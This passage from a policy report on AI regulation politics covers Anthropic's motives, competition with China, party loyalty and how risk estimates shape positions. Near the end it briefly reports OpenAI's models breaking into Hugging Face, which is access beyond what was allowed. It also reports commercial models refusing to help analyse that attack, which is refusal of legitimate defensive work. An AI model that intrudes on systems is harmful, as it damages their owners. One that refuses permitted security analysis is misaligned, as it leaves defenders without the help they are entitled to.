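The evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about AI risk is fairly good. Amodei was working on it by 2016, years before he had a company to protect. Albergotti, a journalist with long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that they weren't faking their concern. Even Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks has interests of his own, and Axios asked in *New AI battle* (2025) whether he was being hypocritical, since he and some of his White House colleagues came from wealthy technology circles.

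Rules can favor large companies even when their supporters are sincere. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, the leading companies already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups don't. Exempting small companies reduces this advantage, but it would not help a large company that wanted to publish a powerful open model.

A better test of motives is whether a company accepts burdens that its competitors don't share. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit to itself. This is some evidence of conviction, but a company that is ahead can probably wait two weeks without losing its lead, and its example may help persuade Congress to restrain everyone else.

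### Competition with China

Nearly everyone in this dispute cites China. Sacks argues that tests would create queues and handicap American companies, because China would not adopt the same rules. The open-weights letter warns that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and to stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models.

People on both sides want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about which policy would keep it ahead. Competition with China explains why some proposals treat models differently depending on where they come from. Someone worried only that nobody can recall published weights would want the same rules for American and Chinese models. The White House exempted American open models from its tests while officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones.

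The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly criticizes Anthropic, arguing that worry about capable AI in the wrong state's hands may be a sound basis for American policy but isn't a safety argument. Whether it is one depends on what counts as safety. This report treats the fear that China could permanently dominate the world as a fear of lasting tyranny, and that fear can lead people to support concentrating AI in American hands.

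### Party loyalty

Politicians and voters may simply follow their party. The best evidence is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but in 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. Beliefs about the danger can't easily explain that gap.

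Besides loyalty, the gap could also reflect a general dislike of regulation, since many Republicans would have the same doubts about rules for banks or factories. The gap had halved in a year, from 32 percentage points to 16. The survey had no question comparing extinction with tyranny, so it can't show whether officials in the two parties weigh them differently.

The alliances often cross party lines. Newsom vetoed a fellow Democrat's bill, and Bannon and Rice signed the same statement. In July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the White House had supported. The administration has also changed course. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vice President Vance's earlier dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety", but by the summer of 2026 the White House was arranging government tests.

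If party loyalty mattered most, Republican voters should have become more favourable to AI tests after the White House did, whether or not they had become more worried about AI. A survey of the same people before and after the change could check this.

### Probabilities and values

Disagreement about probabilities is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) examines the conflict between people who work on AI's present social harms and people who work on alignment. It tentatively concludes that they differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control, and that this affects their views on what to fund and which rules are justified. The essay also warns that the two camps are stereotypes, and it includes no survey measuring the difference.

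LeCun's position largely follows from his belief that extinction is far-fetched. Probability estimates explain less of the disagreement between Amodei and MIRI, who both take the loss of control seriously. Amodei thinks careful companies can build powerful AI safely and says he would stop if he came to believe otherwise, while MIRI wants an international halt. They also disagree about whom to trust and how much people should risk for AI's benefits.

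A person's signature doesn't show how much they think a policy would change the risks of extinction and tyranny, or how bad they think each outcome would be. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a licensing law would add two percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. Ana thinks it would cut extinction risk by four points and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Ben thinks it would cut extinction risk by only one point, but that tyranny is one-fifth as bad. Both should support the law, because by each person's estimates it prevents more expected loss than it adds.

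New evidence could reveal the difference. If both came to believe that the law would remove only half a point of extinction risk, Ana should switch sides and Ben should not. (The numbers are invented.)

The events of July 2026 were a rough version of this test, but people drew different lessons. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a power to shut models down. Nvidia and its allies emphasised that Hugging Face had needed open models to analyse the attack because commercial closed models had refused to help. Neither reaction shows how bad anyone thinks extinction or tyranny would be.
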